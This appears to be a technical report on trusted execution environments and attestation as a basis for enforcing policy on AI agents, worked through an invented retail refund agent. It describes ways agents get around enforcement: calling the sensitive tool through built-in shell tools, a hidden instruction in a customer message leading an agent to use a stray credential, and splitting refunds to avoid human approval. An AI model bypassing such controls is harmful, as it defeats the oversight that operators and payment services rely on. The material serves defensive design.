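# Trusted execution environments as a root of trust for AI policy enforcement: measurement, attestation and re-attestation in epochs

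## What attested policy enforcement is

Attested policy enforcement is a way of running the program that decides what an AI system may do, so that outsiders can check which program the operator started. The program permits, denies or escalates each action according to a policy. It runs inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area that, within a stated threat model, the machine's operator cannot read or silently alter. As the program loads, the processor computes a fingerprint of it, and later signs that fingerprint together with its own firmware version. Anyone with the processor maker's public key can then compare the signed statement with the program they agreed to.

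The hardware comes from confidential computing, which protects data while a machine is processing it. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) cites a 2025 industry survey of more than 600 IT leaders in which 18% of organizations had the technology in production and another 57% were piloting or testing it. The technology's use for AI agents (systems built on a language model that plan steps and call outside tools) is newer. The paper judges several of the hardware components mature enough for targeted deployments but finds no broadly established framework that joins them end to end.

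### A check that nobody outside can see

The rest of this report illustrates the problem with one invented example. A retailer runs an AI agent that issues refunds at 10 requests a second, or 36,000 an hour. The retailer has promised its payment service that every request passes through an enforcement program, that only this program holds the credential that moves money, and that any refund above 200 dollars needs a human signature. The program runs on a server the retailer rents from a cloud provider.

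The payment service receives requests with a valid credential, and they would look the same if an engineer at the retailer had raised the limit to 20,000 dollars, or if an intruder had copied the credential and was calling the service directly. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, describe the general case, in which a negligent or malicious developer claims to run a public guardrail but skips it or runs a modified version, and users cannot tell. They argue that opening the whole agent to inspection is unrealistic because its prompts and design are trade secrets.

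Ordinary credentials do not show what an agent is running. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) points out that an agent can present a correctly issued identity while running a compromised model on tampered infrastructure. *aiAuthZ* (2026) puts the rules, keys and secrets in a gateway outside the agent's host, so a hijacked agent cannot rewrite its own permissions. This protects the retailer from its agent, but the payment service still needs a way to find out what the gateway is running.

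From here on, "attestation" means signed evidence from the hardware about what software it loaded. The word is also used for weaker things. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) uses it for a comparison, inside one process, of the agent's model, tools and system prompt with the values on record. The paper leaves these checks unsigned because, it says, no separate, untrusted party produces the measurement. In the refund example, the retailer is such a party, and the payment service has to believe it. *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, a guide from the research organization RAND, extends the term further, to assurances about a model's fairness or performance.

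### Hashes, signatures and certificate chains

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. The same file always gives the same hash, changing one character gives a different one, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same hash. A measurement is a hash, or a chain of hashes, of the code and configuration loaded into a TEE. AMD's measurements use SHA-384, which produces 48-byte hashes.

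A hash alone doesn't prove where it came from, so the retailer could send the hash of the approved program while running another. A digital signature provides that proof. The signer keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key, and anyone with the public key can confirm that a message came from the holder of the private key and hasn't changed since it was signed. To establish whose public key it is, the checker uses a certificate, which is a signed statement that a certain key belongs to a certain holder. Certificates form a chain from a root key, which the checker obtained from the manufacturer beforehand, down to the key inside one particular processor, and each key signs the certificate for the next. AMD and Intel arrange the links differently.

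Jin and colleagues tested these parts on a prototype agent whose guardrail ran in Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which increased delay by 34% on average. When they changed one line of the guardrail's code, the measurement did not match in any of the 10 trials. Changing a random byte of the signed document broke the signature in all 100 trials. The document also contained a hash of the agent's answer, and changes to the answer were detected in all 100 trials. These results confirm that the prototype computes and checks hashes and signatures correctly, but the trials did not test attacks on the hardware or the signing key.

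### What a TEE isolates

Most cloud software runs in virtual machines. A virtual machine behaves like a complete computer with its own operating system, but it shares a physical server with others. A program called the hypervisor creates these machines, gives them memory and schedules their processor time. Ordinarily it can also read and write everything inside them. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026), a primer from the company Confidential.ai, explains that whoever controls the hypervisor can therefore dump a machine's memory, extract keys from it and modify its code while it runs. In the refund example, that person could copy the payment credential or overwrite the number 200, and the enforcement program could not detect either action.

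A TEE takes this power away from the hypervisor. *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022), by the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body, defines a TEE by three properties: unauthorized parties cannot view the data in use, alter that data, or alter the code. It lists the ability to produce signed evidence only among the features a TEE "may" have, although the consortium's definition of confidential computing does require it. Policy enforcement needs this evidence because without it the payment service cannot tell which program it is dealing with, however well that program is isolated.

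In AMD's version, SEV-SNP, the contents of memory leave the processor chip only when encrypted with a key that the hypervisor never holds, and hardware checks catch attempts to substitute or replay pages of memory. The hypervisor still schedules the virtual machine and carries its network traffic, so the cloud provider can stop refunds altogether, but it cannot secretly change how the program decides them. Sources disagree about physical attacks on a running machine. RAND's guide repeats a vendor's claim that hardware enclaves are tamper-proof against physical access, whereas Asad and colleagues say that SEV-SNP cannot stop invasive physical attacks and cite practical examples.

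SEV-SNP and Intel's counterpart, TDX, protect a whole virtual machine, called a confidential VM. Intel's SGX protects only selected parts of a single application, in a smaller protected area called a process enclave. As Forough and colleagues note, a confidential VM can run an existing service largely unchanged, but it has a larger trusted computing base (TCB), which is all the hardware, firmware and software that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold. For the refund program, the TCB includes an operating system kernel and every library in the image, and a bug in any of them could defeat the 200-dollar rule as completely as a bug in the rule itself.

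### The root of trust

Software that checks other software depends on the components beneath it. *Roots of Trust*, a project page from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), states that a vulnerability in any underlying component can compromise a security mechanism that relies on it. This chain of dependence must end at some component, called the root of trust. One definition in NIST's glossary entry *roots of trust* is "A starting point that is implicitly trusted." A glossary from the US National Academies describes it more concretely as a small component that measures software and firmware and usually holds the long-term secrets that a system uses for attestation. On SEV-SNP, this component is the AMD Secure Processor, a small separate processor on the same chip, which runs its own firmware and signs with a key derived from fuses that AMD set during manufacture.

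Trust extends upward from the root in steps, with each layer measuring the next before starting it. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) presents *Omega*, a system that works this way on SEV-SNP. The AMD hardware measures a small monitor program. A virtual Trusted Platform Module (a software version of the chip that records measurements in ordinary computers) measures each component that loads afterwards, up to the software that manages the agents.

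The payment service cannot check the root by the same method, so it has to accept that AMD's manufacturing, key handling and firmware are sound. Asad and colleagues write that a deployment "trades trust in many parties for concentrated trust in one." The trusted party depends on the product. With Nitro Enclaves, Jin and colleagues rely on Amazon's hypervisor to measure the code and protect the keys, so they trust the layer that SEV-SNP is designed to protect against.

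### Who checks whom

The common vocabulary for these arrangements comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (RFC 9334; Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023) defines roles that apply to any processor. The document is informational, so nobody is required to follow it. In one of its use cases, which closely resembles the refund agent, equipment in a power grid or chemical plant accepts commands only from requesters that are uncompromised and within policy.

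| Role | Task | In the refund example |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces evidence about itself | The confidential VM with the enforcement program, together with the processor that measures and signs |
| Verifier | Appraises the evidence and issues an attestation result | An attestation service that the payment service has chosen |
| Relying party | Decides what to do on the strength of the result | The payment service |
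| Endorser | Vouches for the attester's ability to measure and sign | The processor maker, AMD or Intel |
| Reference value provider | Supplies the measurements to expect | An auditor that has read the source code and built the image itself |

One organization can hold several roles, and the payment service might well run the verifier itself. The choice of who supplies the reference values needs the most care. If the retailer supplied them, the verifier would be comparing the retailer's program with the retailer's own description of it. That would still expose tampering by the cloud provider, but it would not reveal that the retailer had approved a laxer build without telling anyone.

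Birkholz and colleagues describe two routes for the messages. In the passport model, the confidential VM sends its evidence to the verifier, receives an attestation result and presents it to the payment service, as a traveller presents a passport that a government issued after seeing a birth certificate. The VM can show the same result to other relying parties, such as the retailer's bank. In the background-check model, the VM sends its evidence to the payment service, which forwards it unread to the verifier and receives the result, as an employer might call a job applicant's university.

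A passport saves the verifier repeated work, but it describes the machine as it was when the passport was issued. RFC 9334 offers several ways to limit its age. A background check at the time of the request gives a current result, but it also exposes the evidence to the relying party. Neither is practical for every refund. Jin and colleagues measured about 98 milliseconds to generate one attestation document on their system, so generating ten in sequence would take nearly a second. The refund program does better to attest once and use the resulting credential for a limited time.

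The auditor first builds the enforcement program, its operating system and its configuration into one image and publishes the measurement. The retailer launches that image on the rented server, and the processor measures the initial contents of memory before the program runs. The program then generates a key pair, places a hash of the public key in the report data (64 bytes of the evidence that it fills in itself) and has the processor sign the evidence. The verifier follows the signature up the certificate chain to the manufacturer's root key, checks that the firmware is recent enough, and compares the measurement with the auditor's. If everything matches, the payment service encrypts the payment credential to that public key, so that only this instance of the program can decrypt it. The credential expires at the end of a fixed period, called an epoch, and refunds stop unless the program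 produces new evidence to obtain the next one.

### Identity and behaviour

This process identifies the launched software to the payment service. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) carefully describes the result as evidence that the approved software was launched in a genuine TEE. A launch measurement cannot show that the software remains uncompromised, because an attacker who exploits a bug in the running program leaves the measurement unchanged. *AI Identity* (2026) therefore claims too much when it describes the result as proof that the agent is running unmodified code in an uncompromised environment. Asad and colleagues write that the measurement "is identity, not behavior." The hardware will also measure and sign an image that contains a backdoor, and the verifier will reject it only if its hash is not on the approved list.

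Attestation also does not detect a guardrail's unintended errors. One guardrail in the Jin prototype was Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. On a public set of test conversations, it caught 54% of the unsafe ones, and a proof that it ran would be equally valid for those it missed. Users can recompute the measurement only if the guardrail's code is public, which also lets a hostile developer practise getting past it. Jin and colleagues ask developers not to advertise such a proof as proof of safety.

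A refund limit is much simpler than a classifier, and an auditor can read the comparison with 200 and confirm that it is correct. But an agent can avoid the need for a human signature by splitting a 600-dollar refund into three of 200, and the evidence for the program that allowed them is still valid.

The policy may also sit outside the measurement. If the program reads its limit from a file after launch, the retailer can raise it from 200 to 20,000 without changing the measurement. *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026) addresses this by signing the policy inside the VM with a key that the attestation report ties to the measurement, so the parties connecting to the machine can check both the rules and the code. According to the paper, however, its controls do not constrain the meaning of what passes through a permitted channel. The refund agent could therefore still submit a well-formed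 request for 150 dollars on behalf of a customer who never bought anything.

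## Placing the enforcement program so that it cannot be bypassed

The refund program can refuse only the requests that reach it, so every relevant request must pass through it, a requirement called complete mediation. Attestation cannot guarantee this, because its evidence identifies the program inside one confidential VM but doesn't show whether the agent has other routes to the money. In *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026) present a policy gateway modelled on one that their company, Redpanda, runs in production. They assume complete mediation and put paths that bypass the gateway out of scope, so whoever deploys such a gateway must ensure that every relevant request goes through it.

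### Which actions must pass through the program

The retailer's promise concerns refunds, so every call that can move money has to pass through the program. The agent also looks up orders, writes to customers and edits records, and some of those calls can matter too. If the agent is allowed to change an order's recorded price, it can make a larger refund look justified. If it is allowed to issue store credit, it can give away value without contacting the payment service. The retailer has to decide for each call whether it must also pass through the program, because the payment service can check only the calls it receives.

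The gateway of Millstone and colleagues translates each call into typed parts: the caller, the operation, the resource and the fields. If the translation omits a tool or a field that matters to the policy, the gateway has to deny that path or the operator has to govern it separately. Hiding a tool from the agent's list of options doesn't prevent a bypass, because a caller that already knows about the tool can still use it.

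*aiAuthZ* tested two agent runtimes (the software that carries out a model's tool calls) that were connected to an external gateway but still had their built-in shell, file and web tools switched on. The model used those tools to carry out the sensitive action, so the gateway never received a request for it. The paper's main result, that no attack succeeded with the gateway in place, therefore covers only calls routed through the gateway. *aiAuthZ* makes whoever deploys the system responsible for closing this gap by disabling the overlapping tools and locking down outgoing network traffic.

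Coverage can also lapse partway through a task. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* checks an agent's setup only when a request first enters a group of cooperating organizations, not when the request later reaches other agents. If the retailer's agent handed part of a refund to a second agent, a check at the entrance would not detect that the second agent's model had been substituted. A check on the payment call itself would apply whichever agent made the call.

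### Who holds the credential

Suppose the retailer runs the approved program in a confidential VM, the evidence verifies, and the program applies the 200-dollar limit correctly. But the payment credential was also left in a configuration file on the agent's server after testing. A hidden instruction in a customer's message causes the agent to read the file and call the payment service directly with a 5,000-dollar refund. The limit has no effect, even though the attestation is still valid.

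If the program runs on an ordinary server but holds the only copy of the credential, the agent cannot issue a refund without going through it. The retailer's engineers and the cloud provider can still raise the limit or copy the credential, which is why the program belongs in a TEE. But isolation protects the refund limit only if the program has the only copy of the credential to begin with, because anyone with another copy can issue refunds without going through the program.

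Hardware evidence cannot show that no second credential exists, but the payment service can ensure this because it issues the credentials. It can revoke every older key on the retailer's account, accept refund requests only under the key it released to the attested program, and switch off the refund button on the retailer's web dashboard. If it leaves the button on for staff, the guarantee covers only the agent's refunds.

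Both gateway designs keep secrets away from the agent. In Millstone and colleagues' design, the backend credential stays behind the gateway. In *aiAuthZ*, agents refer to a secret by name, and the gateway supplies it only after authorizing a call. But by default, the *aiAuthZ* gateway only returns a verdict and leaves the runtime to carry out the call, so a compromised runtime with its own access to the tool can ignore a refusal. In an optional mode, the gateway forwards permitted calls itself. The refund program needs that arrangement because it must contact the payment service itself.

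The human signature needs similar protection. Millstone and colleagues require a held call to wait for an answer on a channel that the agent can neither read nor forge, and to be denied if it expires without one. A system that later resumes the call must tie the approval to every part of the call that the policy depends on. Otherwise an agent could obtain a signature to send 250 dollars and then send 2,500.

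### Four positions for the check

The position of the check determines what the evidence covers. Designers have put the check at the tool call, around the whole agent, inside the agent's own confidential VM, and where the model generates text.

| Position | What is measured | What arrives later, unmeasured | Must the GPU be attested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway on tool calls | The gateway's image | Tool calls, and any policy file read after launch | No, because the gateway distrusts whatever the model sends |
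| Wrapper around the agent | The wrapper, the guardrail and its settings | The developer's agent | Only if the guardrail is itself a model on a local GPU |
| Monitor in the agent's VM | The monitor in hardware, and the layers above it in software | Whatever tools and web pages return while the agent works | Yes, if outsiders want to know which model ran or to keep prompts secret |
| Filter on token generation | The filter and the policy compiler | Signed policy updates and the model's raw scores | Yes, if the GPU applies the filter |

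The gateway suits the refund example best, so the example uses it from here on. The gateway can run in its own confidential VM, apart from the agent, so the retailer can change the agent's model or prompts daily without changing the gateway's measurement. The auditor has to read only the gateway and what it runs on. Neither of the two published gateways runs in a TEE, and *aiAuthZ* acknowledges that a fully compromised gateway host defeats its design.

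Millstone and colleagues tested a simplified version of their gateway against mock copies of two workplace systems, Jira and ServiceNow, with four models and 3,621 trials. They counted a failure when protected data entered the agent's context, when an exact protected value appeared in its answer, or when a forbidden action took effect. In the main comparison, the failure rate was 57.6% without the gateway and 0.2% with it. Agents completed fewer of the tasks users requested with the gateway (60.9%) than without it (79.1%), but the share completed both usefully and safely rose by about 22 percentage points.

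Four answers still reconstructed a protected value that had never entered the agent's context, and in another trial an agent used the number of rows left after filtering as a clue. These leaks matter less for refunds, where the harm comes from an action rather than a disclosure. For the refund example, the larger gap is that the evaluation left out production write controls, lasting human approvals, and cumulative limits across calls. It therefore provides no evidence about the agent that splits a 600-dollar refund into three.

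### A wrapper around the whole agent

Jin and colleagues' proof-of-guardrail runs the agent inside the enclave with the guardrail, instead of placing an enforcement program between the agent and its tools. The developer packs a public wrapper program, the guardrail and its settings into an image for Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which measures the image at launch. The developer then loads the private agent as a secret input. Inside the enclave, the agent can reach a language model only through a small local server, which applies the guardrail to every input, tool call and output that passes through it.

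For each user input x, the wrapper obtains the agent's response r and requests evidence that contains the measurement and the value d = Hash(x, r). The user checks Amazon's signature, compares the measurement with one computed from the public code, and recomputes d. Since the public code writes d into the evidence, a match shows that the guarded process produced this response for this input.

An implementation can easily fail to pair x with r. In the chat version that Jin and colleagues built, the agent itself requests evidence when a question seems important, and the hash covers only the response. A dishonest developer could then take a guarded "No" to one question and present it, with valid evidence, as the reply to another.

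Because the hardware never measures the private agent, the wrapper has to contain it. An agent that can run arbitrary commands inside the enclave could bypass the guardrail while the measurement stays correct. Jin and colleagues propose restricting what the developer loads to text that cannot execute, such as prompts. The measured image must then also contain no tool that would let those prompts run commands. The tampering tests do not cover this risk, because the experimenters altered the guardrail's code, the evidence or the finished answer in all 210 trials and never had a loaded agent try to escape.

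The agent used GPT-5.1 through an outside service, and the safety classifier, Llama Guard 3, also ran behind an outside interface. The evidence therefore covers only the code that sent text to the classifier. The wrapper can check that the right server answered, but the user still has to trust that the server ran the advertised classifier. This arrangement avoids the need for GPU attestation only because the most important judgement, whether the text is safe, is made outside the measured boundary.

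The researchers ran the same work with and without the enclave. The table includes Loki, an open-source tool that checks factual claims by searching the web.

| Task | In the enclave | Without it | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 safety check | 547 ms | 421 ms | 30% |
| Response on the safety dataset | 2,828 ms | 2,050 ms | 38% |
| Loki fact check | 20,408 ms | 15,964 ms | 28% |
| Response on the factual dataset | 2,408 ms | 1,930 ms | 25% |

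The paper's average of 34% matches the average of the two safety rows alone, while all four rows average 30%. Individual times varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 1.7 seconds on the 2.8-second responses, so the percentages are only rough estimates. Generating the evidence added 97.8 ms, and verifying it added 5.1 ms.

The hourly cost rose by a factor of 18.5, from 1.04 cents to 19.2 cents. Most of the increase comes from the size of the machine, because Nitro has to hold the whole guardrail runtime in memory and so needs a much larger server than the tiny one that would otherwise have been enough. Neither the cost nor the delays carry over directly to confidential VMs on SEV-SNP or TDX.

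Llama Guard caught 54% of unsafe content, and about four in ten of its alarms were false, giving it an F1 score of 0.56 out of 1. Jin and colleagues warn that proof of execution is not proof of safety. In their example, a financial news agent shows a valid proof while misleading its readers, because its developer has found inputs that get past the guardrail. They suggest that users demand proofs only for guardrails that a wider community has tested.

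The proof also protects users only if they ask for it and disregard any answer that lacks it. A payment service that has released its only credential to the attested program does not need to make these checks.

### A monitor inside the agent's own VM

Omega, the system in *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud*, runs many agents and their supervisor in one confidential VM. SEV-SNP lets software inside such a VM run at different hardware privilege levels and can block the lower levels from accessing certain pages of memory. Omega's small monitor runs at the top level. A Linux-based platform and the orchestrator, which contains the policy engine, run at the next level, and the agents run at the lowest. The agents have no direct network access, so they must call tools and other agents through the orchestrator, which evaluates the policy before it forwards anything.

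This design achieves complete mediation by isolating the agent so that its only way out is through the enforcement program. The policy language can restrict which tools an agent calls, with which arguments and how often, and can require a user's consent. For example, a rule could cap the number of refunds, though the predicate it would use counts calls and doesn't add up amounts.

Measuring everything again for each answer would be slow. Omega's "differential attestation" separates what stays the same from what changes:

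1. Startup follows the layer-by-layer measurement described earlier, and it continues only if the firmware and the platform kernel match reference values stored in the monitor.
2. On first contact the user sends a random number. The platform returns hardware evidence that includes this number and a hash of a fresh public key, and the two sides use the key to set up an encrypted channel.
3. When an application first runs, the platform measures its code, model and policy and stores the results. After each request it measures only the input, the user's policy and the output, and combines these with the stored values in one report.

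Attesting the platform took 8.3 seconds, the model 15.6 seconds and the agent 1.6 seconds in the researchers' tests. Each input and output added about 0.2 seconds. The researchers also checked the protocol with Tamarin, a tool for proving properties of security protocols against an attacker who controls the network. They proved that a report which passes verification can come only from a genuine Omega instance, assuming the underlying CPU and GPU attestation works.

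To test the policies, the researchers used planted instructions to attempt five types of attack on an agent, including leaking data and repeating a purchase. Depending on the type, 90% to 100% of attempts succeeded without policies and none succeeded with them. In one type, the attacker changes the amount of a transfer, and the attack fails only if the user notices the change and declines. The researchers wrote a policy for each scenario and used mock tools, so the result shows that a suitable rule blocks the attack it was written for. With planted instructions present, the best of three models completed 71% of its tasks without policies and 81% with them, compared with 99% when there was no attack. A policy check took about 40 ms, less than 2.5% of the time one model request took.

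The prototype lacked the isolation between privilege levels that is supposed to make bypass impossible, and the evaluation ran without the measured startup. The tests therefore show how the policy engine decides about calls it receives, but not whether an agent could reach the engine's memory or send traffic around it. The researchers estimated that the isolation would add no more than 0.03% to running time, but its strength remains untested.

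*AgenTEE* (Abdollahi, Maheri et al., 2026) isolates components more strictly by giving the agent, the model and each third-party application its own confidential VM. It builds on Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture, a counterpart to SEV-SNP and TDX that also targets phones and other small devices. The hardware measures a public image in each VM. The VM's owner verifies the evidence, then sends in the private code, prompts or model weights over an encrypted connection. Another party that checks the same measurement learns which public image started but not what the owner loaded afterwards.

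In the refund example, a payment application in its own VM could hold the credential, and a hijacked agent in another VM could not read it. But *AgenTEE* has no policy engine, so the application would refund any amount the agent requested. The 200-dollar rule would have to go into the payment application's VM, which amounts to building the gateway there. Abdollahi and colleagues measured less than 5.15% extra delay compared with ordinary processes. No commercial Arm hardware with these features existed, so they used a prototype board without GPU support. A single query on that board took between about 98 and 485 seconds.

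### When the GPU belongs inside the boundary

SEV-SNP and TDX protect a VM's ordinary memory. Language models usually run on GPUs, though, and the hypervisor can read a GPU's memory unless the GPU has a confidential mode, as NVIDIA's H100 does. Whether the verifier needs evidence from the GPU depends on the claim. If an attested gateway checked each call, the verifier can confirm that "no refund above 200 dollars left without a signature" without evidence from the GPU. It does need that evidence to confirm that "this model assessed the claim" or "nobody else saw the customer's letter".

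Omega makes claims of the latter kind, so it attests both processors. Its platform checks the GPU's identity, firmware version and confidential mode against certificates rooted in NVIDIA. The two sides then authenticate each other and encrypt all traffic between CPU and GPU. When a user asks for evidence, the platform places a hash of the GPU's report in the report data of the AMD evidence. Without that hash, an operator could present genuine evidence from this VM with a genuine report from a GPU in another machine.

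*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* reports that the confidential mode reduced throughput by under 3% and increased the wait for the first word of an answer from about 20 ms in an ordinary container to 31 ms. The larger drawback is that the verifier must trust NVIDIA as well as AMD, and attacks on CPU TEEs can extend to GPU attestation. There is no reason to accept that drawback for the refund limit.

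### A filter on token generation

Sharma (2026), in *Ethical Hyper-Velocity (EHV)*, moves the check into the model's output. A language model writes one token (a word or part of one) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities in proportion to exp(score). EHV compiles the policy into a finite automaton, a list of states with the tokens permitted in each. It works out the current state from the tokens written so far and then changes the score L[k] of each token k:

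L′[k] = L[k] if the automaton permits k, and L′[k] = −∞ otherwise.

Masking sets a forbidden token's score to −∞, and since exp(−∞) is zero, the model cannot pick that token, however high its original score was. For example, the automaton can limit whole-dollar refunds to $200 when the model writes them one digit at a time. After "20" it permits another "0" or the end of the number, and it masks the digits 1 to 9. After "200" it permits only the end. Sharma's own example is a maximum dose for a cancer drug given to children. A case that needs clinical judgement goes to a human.

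The guarantee concerns the form of an action, and Sharma acknowledges that a permitted dose can still do harm in combination with another drug. The guarantee also depends on the grammar being correct. When several independent rules apply at once, combining their automata can multiply the number of states, so three rules of 100 states each could need up to a million.

Masking the model's output doesn't stop other software on the host from calling the tool, so masking alone would leave the refund account as exposed as it would be behind a gateway whose key had been copied. EHV addresses this by tying each short-lived action credential to the TEE's measurement and renewing the attestation at fixed intervals.

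The description is inconsistent about where the masking happens. The architecture figure shows the model on a GPU labelled untrusted, which sends its raw scores to the TEE for masking. An appendix also places the filter in the VM's encrypted memory. But according to a performance note in the threat model, the masking runs on the GPU, outside the CPU's protections. The note adds that the TEE could calculate each mask in advance and push it to "a secure GPU memory buffer".

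These designs differ in security because an untrusted GPU that applies the mask can also skip it. To prevent that, the operator would have to either attest the GPU, which EHV's trust assumptions do not mention, or have the TEE check the chosen tokens. Sharma's pseudocode comes close to the second option, because at every step it replays all earlier tokens through the automaton and denies the action if one was not allowed. For this to work, the replay must run inside the TEE and must also cover the final token before the action leaves.

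The masking presumably moved to the GPU for speed. Sharma aims for enforcement in under a millisecond and estimates that applying the mask takes 0.033 ms per token, but reports no latency measurements from real hardware. The paper lists this among its limitations and sets out a plan for tests on SEV-SNP.

Sharma also claims that if the enforcement program is breached, no actions will be permitted, because the keys for signing policies and the software for checking audit records are kept outside the TEE. This does not follow. An attacker who controls the program does not need to forge a policy and can leave the genuine one in place, ignore the automaton and approve everything. Sharma concedes in the next paragraph that an attacker who runs code in the VM compromises the token filtering. The audit records are no safeguard either, because the TEE signs them, and an attacker who controls the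 signing program could produce false records with valid signatures. A program can fail closed when the network drops or a deadline passes, but only while it is still running its own code.

The paper checks its enforcement logic with TLC, a model checker that explores every state a simplified description of the system can reach. TLC generated 1,738 states, 324 of them distinct, and found none in which an invalid action was approved. The description had three possible actions (a safe dose, an unsafe dose and a case to escalate) and at most five policy versions. Policy updates, network failures and actions could occur in any order. A check of this size can catch errors in the order of events, such as a switch to a new policy halfway through an action.

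The check leaves most of the system unproved. Sharma notes that the description omits several agents acting at once, realistic conflicts between policy updates from different machines, and unlimited sequences of versions. The check also did not examine the running code, the translation of a written policy into a grammar, or the split of work between CPU and GPU. None of the description's five variables represents an attacker inside the enforcement program, so the 324 states do not cover what happens after a breach.

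## Building an image whose measurement can be predicted

Before the retailer can launch the refund gateway, the auditor has to calculate its reference value, the measurement that the verifier should expect. The auditor has to do this on a machine the host doesn't control. If the auditor instead launched the image on the rented server and recorded the resulting measurement, and the host had already swapped in a modified kernel, the auditor would be approving that kernel.

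### Computing the reference value

The calculation is possible because the measurement depends only on how the virtual machine starts. On SEV-SNP, when the host passes the kernel directly to the virtual machine, the inputs are:

- the firmware, usually a build of the open-source OVMF, which starts the virtual machine
- the Linux kernel
- the initial ramdisk, a small temporary file system that the kernel uses while it prepares the real disk
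- the kernel command line, a line of text with the kernel's settings
- the starting state of each virtual CPU

Virtee's open-source tool *sev-snp-measure* takes the files, the command line and the number and type of virtual CPUs, and prints the expected measurement as 96 hexadecimal characters. The CPU type matters because the starting state can include a code for the processor model. The number matters too, so the same gateway has a different measurement on two virtual CPUs than on four. If the cloud provider uses two firmware versions, two processor models and three machine sizes, the auditor has to publish twelve reference values for one program.

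*AMD SEV-SNP Expected Launch Measurement Verification* (Aleksander, 2026) shows customers of the hosting company Onidel how to predict a measurement. They pack the kernel, ramdisk and command line into one file, a unified kernel image, and calculate the measurement with virtee's tool. In the guide's example, the running machine's attestation report contains the same value. Onidel supplies the firmware and promises at least three days' notice before changing it, so that customers can recalculate. If the auditor missed a notice, the verifier would reject a sound gateway once it restarted on the new firmware.

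The firmware must not depend on saved settings either. In QEMU documentation written for SEV-SNP's predecessors, Murik warns against firmware that keeps settings in a separate storage area, because the measurement does not cover that area.

### Why the same source gives different measurements

When a measurement differs from the reference value, the verifier cannot tell whether the change behind it was harmless. *Securing Linux VM boot with AMD SEV measurement*, a talk by Murik and Franke on an earlier generation of AMD's technology, notes that every change to the kernel, ramdisk or command line invalidates the expected value, and lists this among the things to improve for users.

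Suppose the auditor compiles the gateway at 09:14:07 and the payment service compiles the same source a second later. If the compiler writes the time into the program, the two files will differ by one character and their measurements won't match. Asad and colleagues name unpinned dependencies as another cause. A dependency is unpinned when the build instructions specify a library's current version instead of one exact file. The auditor might get version 2.4.1 in March and the payment service version 2.4.2 in April, even though nobody has changed the gateway's own code.

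A build is reproducible when the same source, tools and settings give identical bytes on any machine. The payment service can then rebuild the image itself instead of trusting the machine on which the auditor built it. The build tools Nix, Bazel and Yocto help by fixing the exact version of each input. But *Kettle* (Arko and Asad, 2026) explains that fixing the inputs in Nix does not guarantee identical output. A compiler that writes the current time into its output will produce different bytes from the same inputs, and one such difference anywhere in the image changes the measurement.

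### How often outsiders can rebuild a TEE program

*They don't care about this* (Wilde, Gutfleisch and colleagues, 2026) tested how many real TEE programs outsiders can reproduce. It selected 115 active deployments, 95 from a public list of open-source SGX projects and 21 from the Microsoft and Google cloud marketplaces, with one appearing in both. Of the 115, 95 used SGX, 15 used SEV-SNP, three used TDX and two did not specify a technology.

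Where developers had published both source code and either a measurement or a finished binary, the researchers followed the public build instructions and compared their result with the published one. If that failed, they asked the developers for help.

| Outcome | Deployments |
|---|---|
| Neither source code nor a reference | 22 |
| Reference only | 7 |
| Source code only | 59 |
| Both, but the measurement did not match or the build failed | 17 |
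| Reproduced with the developers' help | 3 |
| Reproduced from public instructions alone | 7 |

Only ten of the 115 deployments, or 8.7%, were reproducible. The paper's headline figure of 91% unreproducible includes 88 deployments that the researchers could not test. Of the 27 they could test, 37% were reproducible. The largest group, 59 deployments, had public source code but no reference. Publishing one would let outsiders try to reproduce those builds, though some would surely still fail.

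The researchers found the cause of failure in nine cases. Three builds matched after the developers supplied missing details. Microsoft's CCF, for example, needed the exact directory path of the original build. Gramine's instructions specified Ubuntu 22.04, but the measurement matched only on Debian 11 with the developers' exact dependencies and settings. Two other projects relied on packages that were no longer available, and a third had dependencies that its developers could not fully identify. Two more projects generated a new certificate during every build, and one included a secret that outsiders cannot have. The cause of the remaining eleven failures is unknown.

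The refund gateway avoids the certificate problem because it generates its key pair only after launch, so the image needs no secret or random value.

Among the 84 non-academic deployments, the researchers reproduced three of the seven built with Nix, Bazel or Yocto, but only three of the 57 with no specified build system. The difference across build systems was statistically significant (p = 0.012). But seven projects is a small sample, and a team that chooses Nix probably already cares about reproducibility. The researchers found no significant difference in reproducibility between SGX, SEV-SNP and TDX.

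Wilde and colleagues also interviewed 12 SGX developers, and only one called reproducibility a priority. The researchers reproduced four SEV-SNP deployments without help, which suggests that newer confidential VMs can be made reproducible, though one developer said they contain so much software that guaranteeing it is "virtually impossible". Another developer's team needed one full-time employee for five to six weeks to make its build reproducible. That seems a reasonable amount of work for a program that controls payments, but developers have little reason to do it unless a customer such as the payment service insists.

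If the retailer cannot make its build reproducible, it can run the build inside a TEE. Arko and Asad describe Kettle, their company's tool for this. Kettle builds the program in a confidential VM and writes a document listing the source version, dependencies, tools and hashes of the output. It places a hash of that document in the report data, so the hardware's signature covers the whole document. The payment service checks the signature and hashes instead of repeating the build.

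The payment service must still know the measurement of the VM that ran the build. Arko and Asad therefore make Kettle and its VM image reproducible, so anyone can rebuild them once and then rely on them for many programs. But this approach makes the build record depend on the hardware too, so an attacker who could forge AMD's signatures could falsify both the build record and the evidence from the running gateway. A rebuild on the auditor's own computer would still expose a false build record.

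### Extending the measurement to the disk

The launch measurement doesn't cover files that the virtual machine reads from disk after it starts. In Aleksander's example, the command line names the disk to use but contains no hash of its contents. If the refund program were on that disk, someone with write access could replace the program without changing the measurement.

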